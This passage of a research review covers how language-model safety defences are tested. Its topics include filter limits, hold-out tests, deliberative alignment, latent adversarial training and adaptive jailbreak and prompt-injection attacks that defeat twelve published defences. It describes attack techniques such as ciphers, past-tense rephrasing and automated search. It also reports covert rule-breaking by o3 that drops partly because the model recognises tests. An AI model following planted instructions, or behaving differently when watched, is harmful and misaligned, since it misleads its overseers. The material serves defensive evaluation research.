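Results against existing attacks are more encouraging for filters that use little computation. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that current filters can often block most existing jailbreaks, especially those not designed to evade a filter. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried to measure the limit directly by giving filters increasing amounts of computation. The rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off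 above zero. They interpret this as the lowest rate such filters can reach, but they used keywords to judge harm, and several of the filters also relied on keywords. The result may therefore be due to these crude methods rather than a mathematical limit.

### The defender's options and their prices

A developer can avoid the theorem's limit by giving the filter as much computation as the model. This could roughly double the cost of each request and make users wait longer. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as capable as the model would also need aligning, and that a developer who had aligned it could use it in place of the model.

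Running the compute-heavy filter only on prompts that a lighter filter flags as suspicious would save compute. That should help with ciphers that look like gibberish, but not with the prompts in the proof, because the lighter filter has no way to identify them as suspicious.

Another option is to monitor the model while it answers. To respond to a hidden request, *M*′ has to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, so the plain request must exist somewhere in its computation, where a probe could read it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly argues for reading a model's internal states, which an external filter cannot access. The theorem assumes a filter without access to the model's internals, so it does not rule out a probe that uses little compute, but it does not show that one would work either. Derya and Sunar's attacks on JBShield show that attackers can adapt to detectors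 of this kind.

Only someone with access to the weights can use a probe, so regulators and most customers would depend on the developer. Ball and colleagues argue that auditing bodies should have this access. An output filter that reads only the text can also stop a plainly harmful answer, however well the attacker hid the request. But either the answer is delayed while the filter checks it, or the user may see part of it before the filter stops it.

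A developer could instead refuse any prompt or answer that the filter cannot read. This would hurt programmers and speakers of low-resource languages most. It would not stop the disguised prompts in the proof, because those prompts are readable.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a much stricter version in which the system accepts only approved templates for prompts and answers. The developer can check every template in advance, and if the list is short enough, there is no room to hide a puzzle. But the system becomes little more than a lookup table and loses most of a language model's usefulness. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking harmless text can also reduce safety, for example if it contained a warning or a remedy.

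If a model contains no dangerous information about a subject, a hidden request gains the attacker very little. Dutt and colleagues point out that ordinary safety training makes harmful answers less likely but does not remove the model's ability to give them. The developer would instead have to keep the dangerous material out of the training data, which Quanta Magazine calls challenging at best because modern models train on nearly the whole internet. The model would also be less useful to legitimate researchers in the same field, and an attacker might supply some of the missing information in the prompt. A filter, by contrast, is easy to change when someone discovers a new jailbreak after release.

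A developer can control an AI agent's actions as well as its text. No filter that only reads a program's text can always determine whether the program will ever send an email. But Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on sending email if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. The developer has to specify the forbidden actions in advance and make sure that none can bypass the monitor. Such a monitor gives no protection when the harm comes from what a person does after reading the agent's answer.

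## Tests on attacks left out of training

Although there is a proof that no filter can catch every disguise, researchers can still estimate how well a particular defence will cope with a new one by running a hold-out test. They train the defence on some kinds of attack, then test the finished defence on other known kinds that they left out of training.

The held-back attacks must not influence any part of the defence, including its threshold. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) set their detector's threshold using only known attack methods. If they had adjusted it after seeing scores on the held-back attacks, those attacks would no longer have been unseen.

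### Holding out prompts, variants and families

The developer who trains on harmful requests in base64 and ROT13 could hold back for testing some of the requests, a variant such as a shift of seven letters, or a whole family such as translation. The table shows how three idealized defences would do on each test.

| What the defence learned to do | New requests in base64 and ROT13 | Shift of seven letters | Translation into Swahili |
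|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize text in base64 or ROT13 and block it | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Decode base64 and any letter shift, then run an English filter | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Work out what the request means and judge that | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All three defences pass the easiest test. Only the test on a held-out family of attacks distinguishes the second defence from the third. Even then, a defence might pass on Swahili only because the developer had trained the English filter's replacement on several languages.

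Languages suit such tests because translation keeps the request the same and the experimenter can choose the training languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. Training only in English did not make the models safe in other languages, even for types of harm that the English examples covered. Training in several languages improved safety without lowering scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge. Like the repair that Deng and colleagues tested, multilingual training depends on having examples in advance.

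### Teaching a model the rules

Ordinary safety training shows a model examples of requests to refuse, and the model has to infer the rules from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the rules directly. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1. The reasoning that such a model writes out is called its chain of thought.

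OpenAI blamed many failures on two features of earlier training. Models had to respond instantly, even to complicated requests, and had to infer the safety policy from large numbers of labelled examples. Some earlier methods used a written policy only to produce the labels, without including its text in the model's training data.

Deliberative alignment has these steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
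2. It gives the model prompts sorted by safety category and puts the relevant policy in the standing instructions. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the policies, judges the results and filters out the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy text and fine-tunes the model on what remains: the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. The model now has to produce reasoning about a policy that is no longer in front of it, so it learns the content of the policy as well as how to apply it.
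5. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to further prompts, and the judge takes the place of human raters by scoring the responses against the policies.

Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand. In the accompanying paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues argue that this advantage will matter more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to label the models' answers. They also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. Fine-tuning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about the policies, and reinforcement learning refined that reasoning.

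The method could help against disguised requests because a rule about content applies to a request in any form. Once the model has decoded a message, it can compare the plain text with the policy, so it should not matter whether the safety training included that cipher. This only works if the model can decode the request and then consults the policy.

### The ROT13 example

OpenAI published a chain of thought in which o1 did both. A user had asked in ROT13 how an adult website could take payments that the police could not trace. In the unencoded part of the prompt, the user told the model to answer in plain text and not to print the decoded message.

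In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request letter by letter, without showing the result to the user. It reasoned that running such a site might be legal but that wanting to avoid the police suggested a crime, and that under OpenAI's policy it should not help people break the law. It hesitated over the instruction to complete the request in plain text, but concluded that the user was trying to trick it and refused in a single sentence.

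The ban on printing the decoded text would have been a bigger obstacle for a model without a chain of thought, because such a model would have had nowhere else to write it. The ability to decode ROT13 also helped o1 refuse. A year and a half earlier, Wei and colleagues had called for safeguards that match a model's abilities in this way.

One example chosen by the developer is weak evidence. ROT13 is among the best-known ciphers, and this user stated the bad intention outright. It would have been harder for the model to decode an invented cipher, or to reason about a request whose purpose was unclear even in plain English.

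### What OpenAI's results support

OpenAI found that o1 was more robust than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, and that it did not refuse more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, another public test set. This rules out the simplest explanation for its robustness, that the new training made the model refuse more of everything.

The informative test for ciphers and languages compares a model trained on all the safety data with one trained without the encoded and non-English examples. If both refuse encoded requests about equally often, the second has extended the rules to a form missing from its safety training. OpenAI's announcement reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios" but gives no figures and does not describe the scenarios. The o1 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, makes a narrower claim, about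 resisting "known jailbreaks".

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, objected that people had essentially designed the test jailbreaks, even if they were new to o1, against models that do not decode a prompt and check it against a policy. He expected new jailbreaks aimed at the chain of thought, and said OpenAI was well aware of the problem. He also thought the method would stop most jailbreaks in circulation, since many look like jailbreaks to anyone who examines them.

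I think the objection is right, and it applies to nearly every hold-out test. The held-back attacks usually predate the defence, so the test measures how the defence handles attacks it wasn't trained on, but not how attackers respond to it.

### Similar training on open models

Other researchers have tried related methods on models whose training they control. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* trained models on reasoning that follows written guidelines, keeping only examples in which the reasoning matched the guidelines and the model refused when it should. It reports that these models resisted out-of-distribution attacks better than models given ordinary refusal training.

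*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gives a clearer example of testing on a family of attacks left out of training. Its safety training used only plainly worded harmful requests. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model was still much more robust than the version without this training to three kinds of attack, one of which puts the request in the past tense. It was less robust on WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreak prompts, and training on the full dataset the examples came from did not help much. The paper concludes that safety training needs to include some adversarial prompts. If the researchers had tested only the first three attacks, they could have concluded that plain requests were enough.

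Scores on held-out tests can also mislead if a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* used deliberative alignment to discourage covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. Across 26 out-of-distribution evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. The study did not examine jailbreaks, but a model might likewise refuse a jailbreak in a benchmark because it recognizes the test.

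### Does the reasoning decide the answer?

Deliberative alignment assumes that the chain of thought influences whether the model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this assumption in four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

A probe trained on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought, before the model had written any reasoning, predicted eventual refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance.

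The researchers then cut chains of thought short and had the model write eight final answers from each cut-off point. If *q* is the share of those answers that are refusals, their measure of how undecided the model still is equals

4 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, its average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.19. About 74% of the apparent reversals in the text came when the outcome was nearly fixed.

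Turning reasoning off altogether left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With reasoning on, three models complied more often and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often, but none got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

As Ri and colleagues point out, an early decision can be a good one, since many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. But if a model has to decode an enciphered message step by step, it can't detect harmful content before it starts. A decision made then could be based only on how the prompt looks, so the model would either refuse harmless encoded questions or answer harmful ones. The ROT13 example suggests that o1 did wait before deciding, but the four models in this study are much smaller than leading commercial ones, and the study examined refusals in general, not ciphers.

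The researchers also tried several published methods for making models deliberate more about safety. Most of those that reduced harmful answers also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studied the failures that remain after training. The researchers showed seven reasoning models the policies, had them write safety reasoning, and trained six smaller models on it. None of the test prompts appeared in this training data. A larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student, and students kept some unsafe behaviour even after reinforcement learning.

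When the researchers collected eight responses to each prompt, many prompts that had initially produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. Giving safe answers most of the time is still poor protection against an attacker who can repeat the prompt.

The unsafe answers were also closer to what the student would have written before the safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang took this as a sign that the student had kept its old behaviour despite learning the new reasoning. To get safer answers, they picked whichever of the eight responses had activations least like the original model's. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but reduced scores by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The students had at most 14 billion weights and learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's model generated its own,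 so o1 and its successors may not fail in the same way.

### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Unlike deliberative alignment, which still needs a set of training prompts, latent adversarial training tries to do without examples of the attack. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* because nobody can search every possible input for harmful behaviour, and ordinary adversarial training struggles with failures unlike those it trained on.

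Their method changes the model's activations directly. Call the layers up to some point *f* and the remaining layers *g*, so that the model's output for a prompt *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). For a harmful prompt, training looks for the weights that achieve

minimum over the weights of [ maximum over δ of loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), refusal) ], with the length of δ at most ε

Here δ is a change to the activations, and the loss is high when the model does not refuse. The training algorithm first finds the δ that makes the model least likely to refuse. It then updates the weights so that the model refuses despite δ, and repeats both steps. Ordinary adversarial training instead applies the change to the input, *x*.

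The earlier example with two activations shows why this might help against a disguise. The activations for harmful prompts averaged (5, 4) in English, where the model refused, and (2, 2) in the other language, where it answered. The distance between those points is about 3.6. If ε is 4, training on the English prompts alone can reach (2, 2) and teach the model to refuse there.

The value of ε is a compromise. Harmless English prompts averaged (1, 1), a distance of 5 from the harmful ones, so an ε of 5 or more would train the model to refuse activations typical of harmless questions. If ε were 3, training would never reach the other language.

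Casper and colleagues used latent adversarial training to remove trojans without examples of their triggers, and to defend against classes of attack absent from training. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It is a good stand-in for an unforeseen failure because the experimenter knows the trigger and can leave it out of the defence's training data. The researchers describe the method as a promising tool.

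*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later variant that directs the changes at particular harmful behaviours. This variant requires the developer to specify the behaviour, but not the prompt that would cause it. That is a reasonable trade-off for jailbreaks, since developers usually know what they want to prevent better than how someone will ask for it.

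The method works only against disguises that leave the model's activations close to those a plain request produces. Translation into a well-supported language probably does this, but a cipher that the model decodes only while writing its answer may not.

### Using the calendar

In all these tests, the experimenter chose which attacks to hold back. Experimenters can instead train a defence on all attacks up to a certain date and test it on those people tried afterwards, so that the attackers determine which attacks are new.

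In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from ten months of dated conversations, both harmless and malicious. Qian and colleagues cite the work as evidence that detectors get worse as new attacks appear. Piet and colleagues proposed two remedies.

One detector keeps retraining. People label its first month of data, and after that it trains on its own labels. It performed as well as a detector trained on correct labels for the whole ten months. This suggests that jailbreaks mostly changed gradually over that period, so a detector trained on one batch could label enough of the next correctly to stay accurate. An abrupt change would be more dangerous, because if the detector labeled a wholly new disguise as harmless, it would then train on that mistake.

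The other remedy separates the reusable part of a suspected jailbreak, the template, from the harmful request inside it, and tests whether the template can elicit harmful output. If it can, the template is a jailbreak, even if it doesn't resemble earlier attacks. However, the defender has to run the model on suspicious prompts, and can test an attack only after it appears in the traffic.

A test that holds out attacks by date is valid only if every part of the defence predates those attacks. This includes the underlying language model, whose pretraining data may otherwise describe them. Running a 2026 model on jailbreaks from 2023 is a useful check for old weaknesses, but it is not a hold-out test, because the attacks are older than the model.

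Attacks that appear after a defense is trained may not differ much from those it was trained on. Attackers have little reason to invent a cipher while a reworded role-play still works, so ten months without a new kind of attack may show only that the old methods were good enough.

### The past tense

In July 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that models that refused a harmful request often answered it when it was rephrased as a question about the past. Developers had apparently overlooked this format. The rephrased requests were in ordinary, readable English that a person would hardly call disguised.

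Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought the main reason was that the refusal training examples did not include the past tense. Fine-tuning on past-tense examples fixed the problem, and Llama-3 was already fairly robust when its standing instructions encouraged refusal. By contrast, they said, refusals did generalize to other languages and some encodings. They hypothesized that a model represents the same concept similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently.

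English-only training failed in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment*, so the contrast cannot be so sharp. Refusals seem to carry over to some languages in some models, as the studies of internal activity also found. The past tense still shows how badly people can misjudge what is new to a model, since someone planning a hold-out test would naturally think of leaving out a strange cipher before a change of tense.

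In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested newer models well over a year after the weakness became public. They wrote 60 harmful requests set in Nigeria, on subjects such as fraud, exam cheating and home-made guns, and phrased each in English and Hausa and in several time frames. An automated grader judged the answers, and two experts checked a sample of 270. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for both languages combined.

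| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.2% | 84.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.0% | 87.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.8% | 81.7% | 33.3% |

On average, 60.0% of answers were unsafe when requests were in the present tense, compared with 84.4% in the past tense and 42.8% in the future tense. Said and Sani conclude that the models rely on superficial cues instead of understanding what a request means.

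Some of the extra answers may have been appropriate, because changing the tense of a request changes its meaning, unlike encoding it in base64. Asking how people used to commit a fraud differs from asking how to commit one now, and historians and journalists have good reasons to ask about the past. The high rate for direct requests also suggests that many prompts fell in areas where models are generally permissive, or that the grader was strict. It would be wrong to apply the 84.4% to requests about weapons of mass destruction.

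Changing the language of a request had less effect than changing its tense. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 38% of English requests and 70% of Hausa requests in the present tense, and to 83% and 85% in the past tense. Claude was somewhat safer in Hausa than in English. Holding out only a language would have led to quite different conclusions about the three models than holding out only a tense.

### How far a good score reaches

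Hold-out tests often contain thousands of prompts but only a handful of kinds of attack. How well they predict a defence's performance on another kind depends mainly on the number of kinds. Suppose kinds of attack could be drawn at random, and a defence stopped all three that were held back. A defence that stops only 37% of all kinds would still have a 5% chance of doing this, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Adding more prompts of the same three kinds would not change that figure. If ten kinds were held back instead, a defence would have to stop 74% of all kinds to have the same 5% chance of stopping all ten.

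Even that is optimistic, because researchers do not choose held-out attacks at random. They hold back kinds they already know and can produce in quantity. A good score is evidence that a defence has learned more than its training examples, and it gives reason to expect success against new attacks that differ from the training attacks in the same way as the held-out ones. For example, success on a held-out cipher gives reason to expect success on other ciphers the model can read. It is weak evidence about attacks that change a request's tense, and weaker still about a format that changes something nobody has thought to vary.

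A held-out family also becomes less useful with repeated testing. If a developer sees a poor score, changes the training and tests again on the same family, the later scores partly reflect what the developer learned from the earlier ones. After a few rounds, the family is no longer unanticipated, even if none of its prompts have entered the training data.

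## Tests by attackers who know the defence

In a hold-out test, the attacks do not change in response to the defence. A real attacker who finds that a filter blocks one wording will try another, and an attacker who knows how the filter works can guess which wordings to try first.

Security engineers assume that the attacker knows the design because designs are hard to keep secret. Companies publish papers about their safeguards, employees change jobs, and anyone who uses a system can learn about the design from what it blocks. A leaked design is also slow to replace, since a filter may take months to rebuild, while a company can change a leaked password in minutes.

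Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way through a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "adaptive" has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers mean an attacker who knows the defence, and security researchers mean one who keeps trying and learns from each response. A chatbot user who keeps rewording a refused question learns from the responses but may know nothing about the defence.

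### The failure of image defences

The case for adaptive tests comes largely from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier label it wrongly. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process.

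Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The researchers got around this, defeating six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, but 0.71 becomes 1111111000. A small change has no effect until it crosses a threshold, so an attacker can't use the gradient to choose which way to change a pixel. The developers built an attack for encoded inputs, trained their classifier to resist it, and measured 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth slope when calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. A classifier with similar training but no encoding kept 47%, so the encoding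 had made the classifier easier to attack.

In the original results, adversarial pictures made on a different classifier reduced accuracy to 67%, which was lower than the developers' own attack had managed with full access to the defence. More access should never make an attacker less successful, so the developers' attack must have been working badly.

Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all in 2020. They selected 13 recent defences, most of which had passed such a test, and defeated all 13. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that this is a poor test because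 researchers have tuned existing attacks to existing defences, so those attacks may fail against a new defence even if it is weak.

AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that this was impossible because each defence needed its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the best AI agent of the time could break 21% of a set of real image defences without help. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since devised attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 earlier ones, and argues that developers should treat such automated attacks as a minimum test.

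Tests of image defences usually limited how much an attacker could change a picture, for example to about 3% of the brightness range for each pixel, so attackers and defenders both knew which attacks counted. Defences against disguised requests lack this advantage because nobody has defined a similar limit on how a request can be reworded or encoded.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that research on language models had forgotten these lessons. Most developers tested their defences on fixed lists of prompts or with general-purpose attacks that they had not adapted. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences of four kinds:

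- Prompting defences add text to what the model reads, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside material.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters flag suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check. For example, MELON runs the model a second time with a different task. If the model takes the same actions again, the likely cause is an instruction in the outside material.

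Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in an email or web page that the model reads.

All four attacks followed the same cycle of proposing inputs, scoring the results, keeping the best and using them to propose more. The gradient attack calculated which changes to the text would help. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model read how the defence worked, then wrote inputs and received rewards for progress. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising candidates from a pool. In the fourth attack, people tried to get past the defence themselves.

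The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and checked the successes by hand because an automated attack can learn to fool the grader. The table gives the highest success rate of any automated attack on each defence. Rows with two percentages are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except the MetaSecAlign row, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

| Defence | Kind | Defends against | Static success | Adaptive success |
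|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Jailbreaks | Not given | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | Not given | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | Not given | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
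| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Prompt injection | Not given | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% |

The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. This accuracy was about the same with no defence. MetaSecAlign's developers reported the 2% figure, while Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with a standard attack template.

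Without any defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted instructions in 30% of the static tests, so the rates of 28% for Spotlighting and Model Armor were already poor. Static testing was most misleading for MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and MELON, which had looked almost perfect.

The results also depended on the model. These are the static and search-attack success rates for four models, all for prompt injection:

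| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | PIGuard | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 61% | 23% → 95% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 64% | 0% → 84% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack even without a defence, so testing a new defence on it with that attack would have shown a 0% success rate even if the defence did nothing. Spotlighting and PIGuard considerably reduced the search attack's success rate on this model. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would defeat both defences here too, but did not test this.

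PIGuard was the most resistant defence overall, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. A filter that interferes with so much legitimate work will also stop some attacks by accident. However, Protect AI reduced ordinary performance to the same 39% and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time, so this interference cannot fully explain PIGuard's resistance.

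In the MELON test on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON and in 95% with a full description. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but it did not stop most attacks.

The search tried many disguises without human guidance, including hexadecimal, base64, other languages and unusual formats. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy. These defences failed against familiar methods that the attacker had adapted to them, which shows that an attacker may not need to invent a new kind of attack. The study provides little direct evidence about kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

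Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defences on small models more than half the time in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues, the group that later wrote *PIPETTE*, found a smaller effect in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the rise may not be due to adaptation, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had picked as vulnerable.

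### What people added

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants faced 40 challenges in which they had to plant an instruction that an AI agent would follow. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know whether a defence was in place. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

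People in the contest and the search attack both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and people collectively succeeded in all 29. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination, while the search ran once with a limit of 800 queries. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a developer who relied on a single run of this search would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses that people found.

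Most attempts by people failed. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six models with the defence on. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%, so an attacker with only one try would be much less likely to succeed. But the rates are hard to interpret. In another challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much they had practised.

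### Training on a moving target

The three training defences failed even though their developers had used a mixture of handwritten and computer-generated attacks. Once a model resists every attack in a fixed training set, further training on that set teaches it nothing more. The model may only have learned to recognise a surface feature that the examples share, such as commanding language, in which case an attacker only has to find an input without that feature.

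Adversarial training works better when it generates attacks inside the training loop, as latent adversarial training does. With an image classifier, for example, the program searches after each update for changes to the pictures that fool the new version. A shortcut that stops one round of attacks does not last, because the next search looks for attacks that get past it.

Athalye and colleagues report results that illustrate the difference. A classifier trained on attacks generated inside the training loop kept over 70% accuracy under attack. With the same limit on changes to the pictures, accuracy was about 16% for a classifier trained by a method that prepared its strongest attacks in advance, on another classifier. The gap is very large, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

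This protection covers only the kinds of attack that the search produces. Athalye and colleagues note that training against image changes under one constraint gives only limited protection against changes under a different constraint. Similarly, if a program generates only reworded English requests, there is little reason to expect a model trained on them to resist an invented cipher.

Getting a program to generate varied attacks on language models is difficult. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) compared two programs that learn to write prompt injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith succeeded in 69% of its attempts against Qwen3-4B and RL-Hammer in 33%. But after the model was trained on PISmith's attacks, the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks worked 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. The researchers attribute this partly to the programs finding a few effective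 tricks and repeatedly rewording them.

PIPETTE rewards a generator for successful attacks that use a new strategy. After training on these attacks, three models followed between 0% and 10% of the planted instructions under adaptive attack. PIPETTE collects all its attacks on the original model and generates none against the updated one. Variety therefore seems to provide much of the benefit even without new attacks after each update, although the strategies are still limited to those one generator can discover.

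### When every attack fails

Suppose that 1,000 attacks on a defence all fail. If the attacks are independent and each has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)^1000

If the true attack success rate *p* is about 0.3%, the probability that all 1,000 attacks fail is about 5%. At higher rates the probability is lower, so researchers who see 1,000 failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. For other large numbers of trials without a success, 3 divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit as the full formula.

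A rate of 0.3% may still be too high. An attacker who kept drawing attacks from the same source would have about a 50% chance of at least one success within 230 tries.

More importantly, the calculation describes only that source of attacks. GPT-5 Mini had a static attack success rate of 0%. If that test used the same 80 cases as the search attack, the formula puts the template's true success rate below about 4% with 95% confidence. The search attack still succeeded in 75% of cases, because that rate measures how often an attacker can find an attack that works, not how often one particular template does.

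The attacks also have to be independent. As in a hold-out test, 100 rewordings of each of ten tricks are closer to ten trials than to 1,000. In an adaptive attack, each attempt builds on the previous ones, so a search that fails after 800 queries counts as one failed trial, not 800.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an AI agent that tried to make models reveal secrets, changing its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a program that checked the answers before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, this would put the success rate below 0.02%, but they came from one attacking system that learned as it went, so the real limit is much less certain. The program's task was also easier than a jailbreak filter's,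 because a developer knows which secrets to look for, while harmful advice can take many forms.

### Budgets, feedback and layers

Nasr and colleagues placed no artificial limit on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computation that would take. They accept that a defence can rely on an attack needing more computation than current technology can provide, as in cryptography, but not if a day on a cluster of processors would be enough.

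Others consider this unrealistic. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same limited number of queries, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may lead to detection. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that reviewers apply a double standard, expecting defences to be almost perfect but rarely asking whether the attacks are feasible in practice, and that this discourages researchers from improving useful but imperfect defences.

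The objection has less force against the search attack than one might expect. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, and the highest median for any combination was 110. These medians exclude failed searches, but a patient person could make that many queries. Someone planning a prompt injection can often practise on their own copy of an agent, whereas each attempt to jailbreak a hosted chatbot passes through the developer's systems and may lead to the attacker losing an account. Reporting success rates at several query limits would be more useful to both sides than choosing one limit.

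Another objection is that when Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, they gave their search each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. An attacker can use the score to see whether a rejected attempt came close. Yet the people in the contest also beat the filters without needing the scores, although they could watch the agent's reasoning, which many real attackers cannot.

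A jailbreak result suggests that hiding the score may not help much. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested its own detector against an attack that ignored the detector and only tried to stop the model from refusing. The attack succeeded for 98% of 50 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B, and the detector flagged none of them. The paper therefore claims only that the detector catches new harmful inputs from people who are not adapting to the defence. This is still useful, since many attackers do not adapt.

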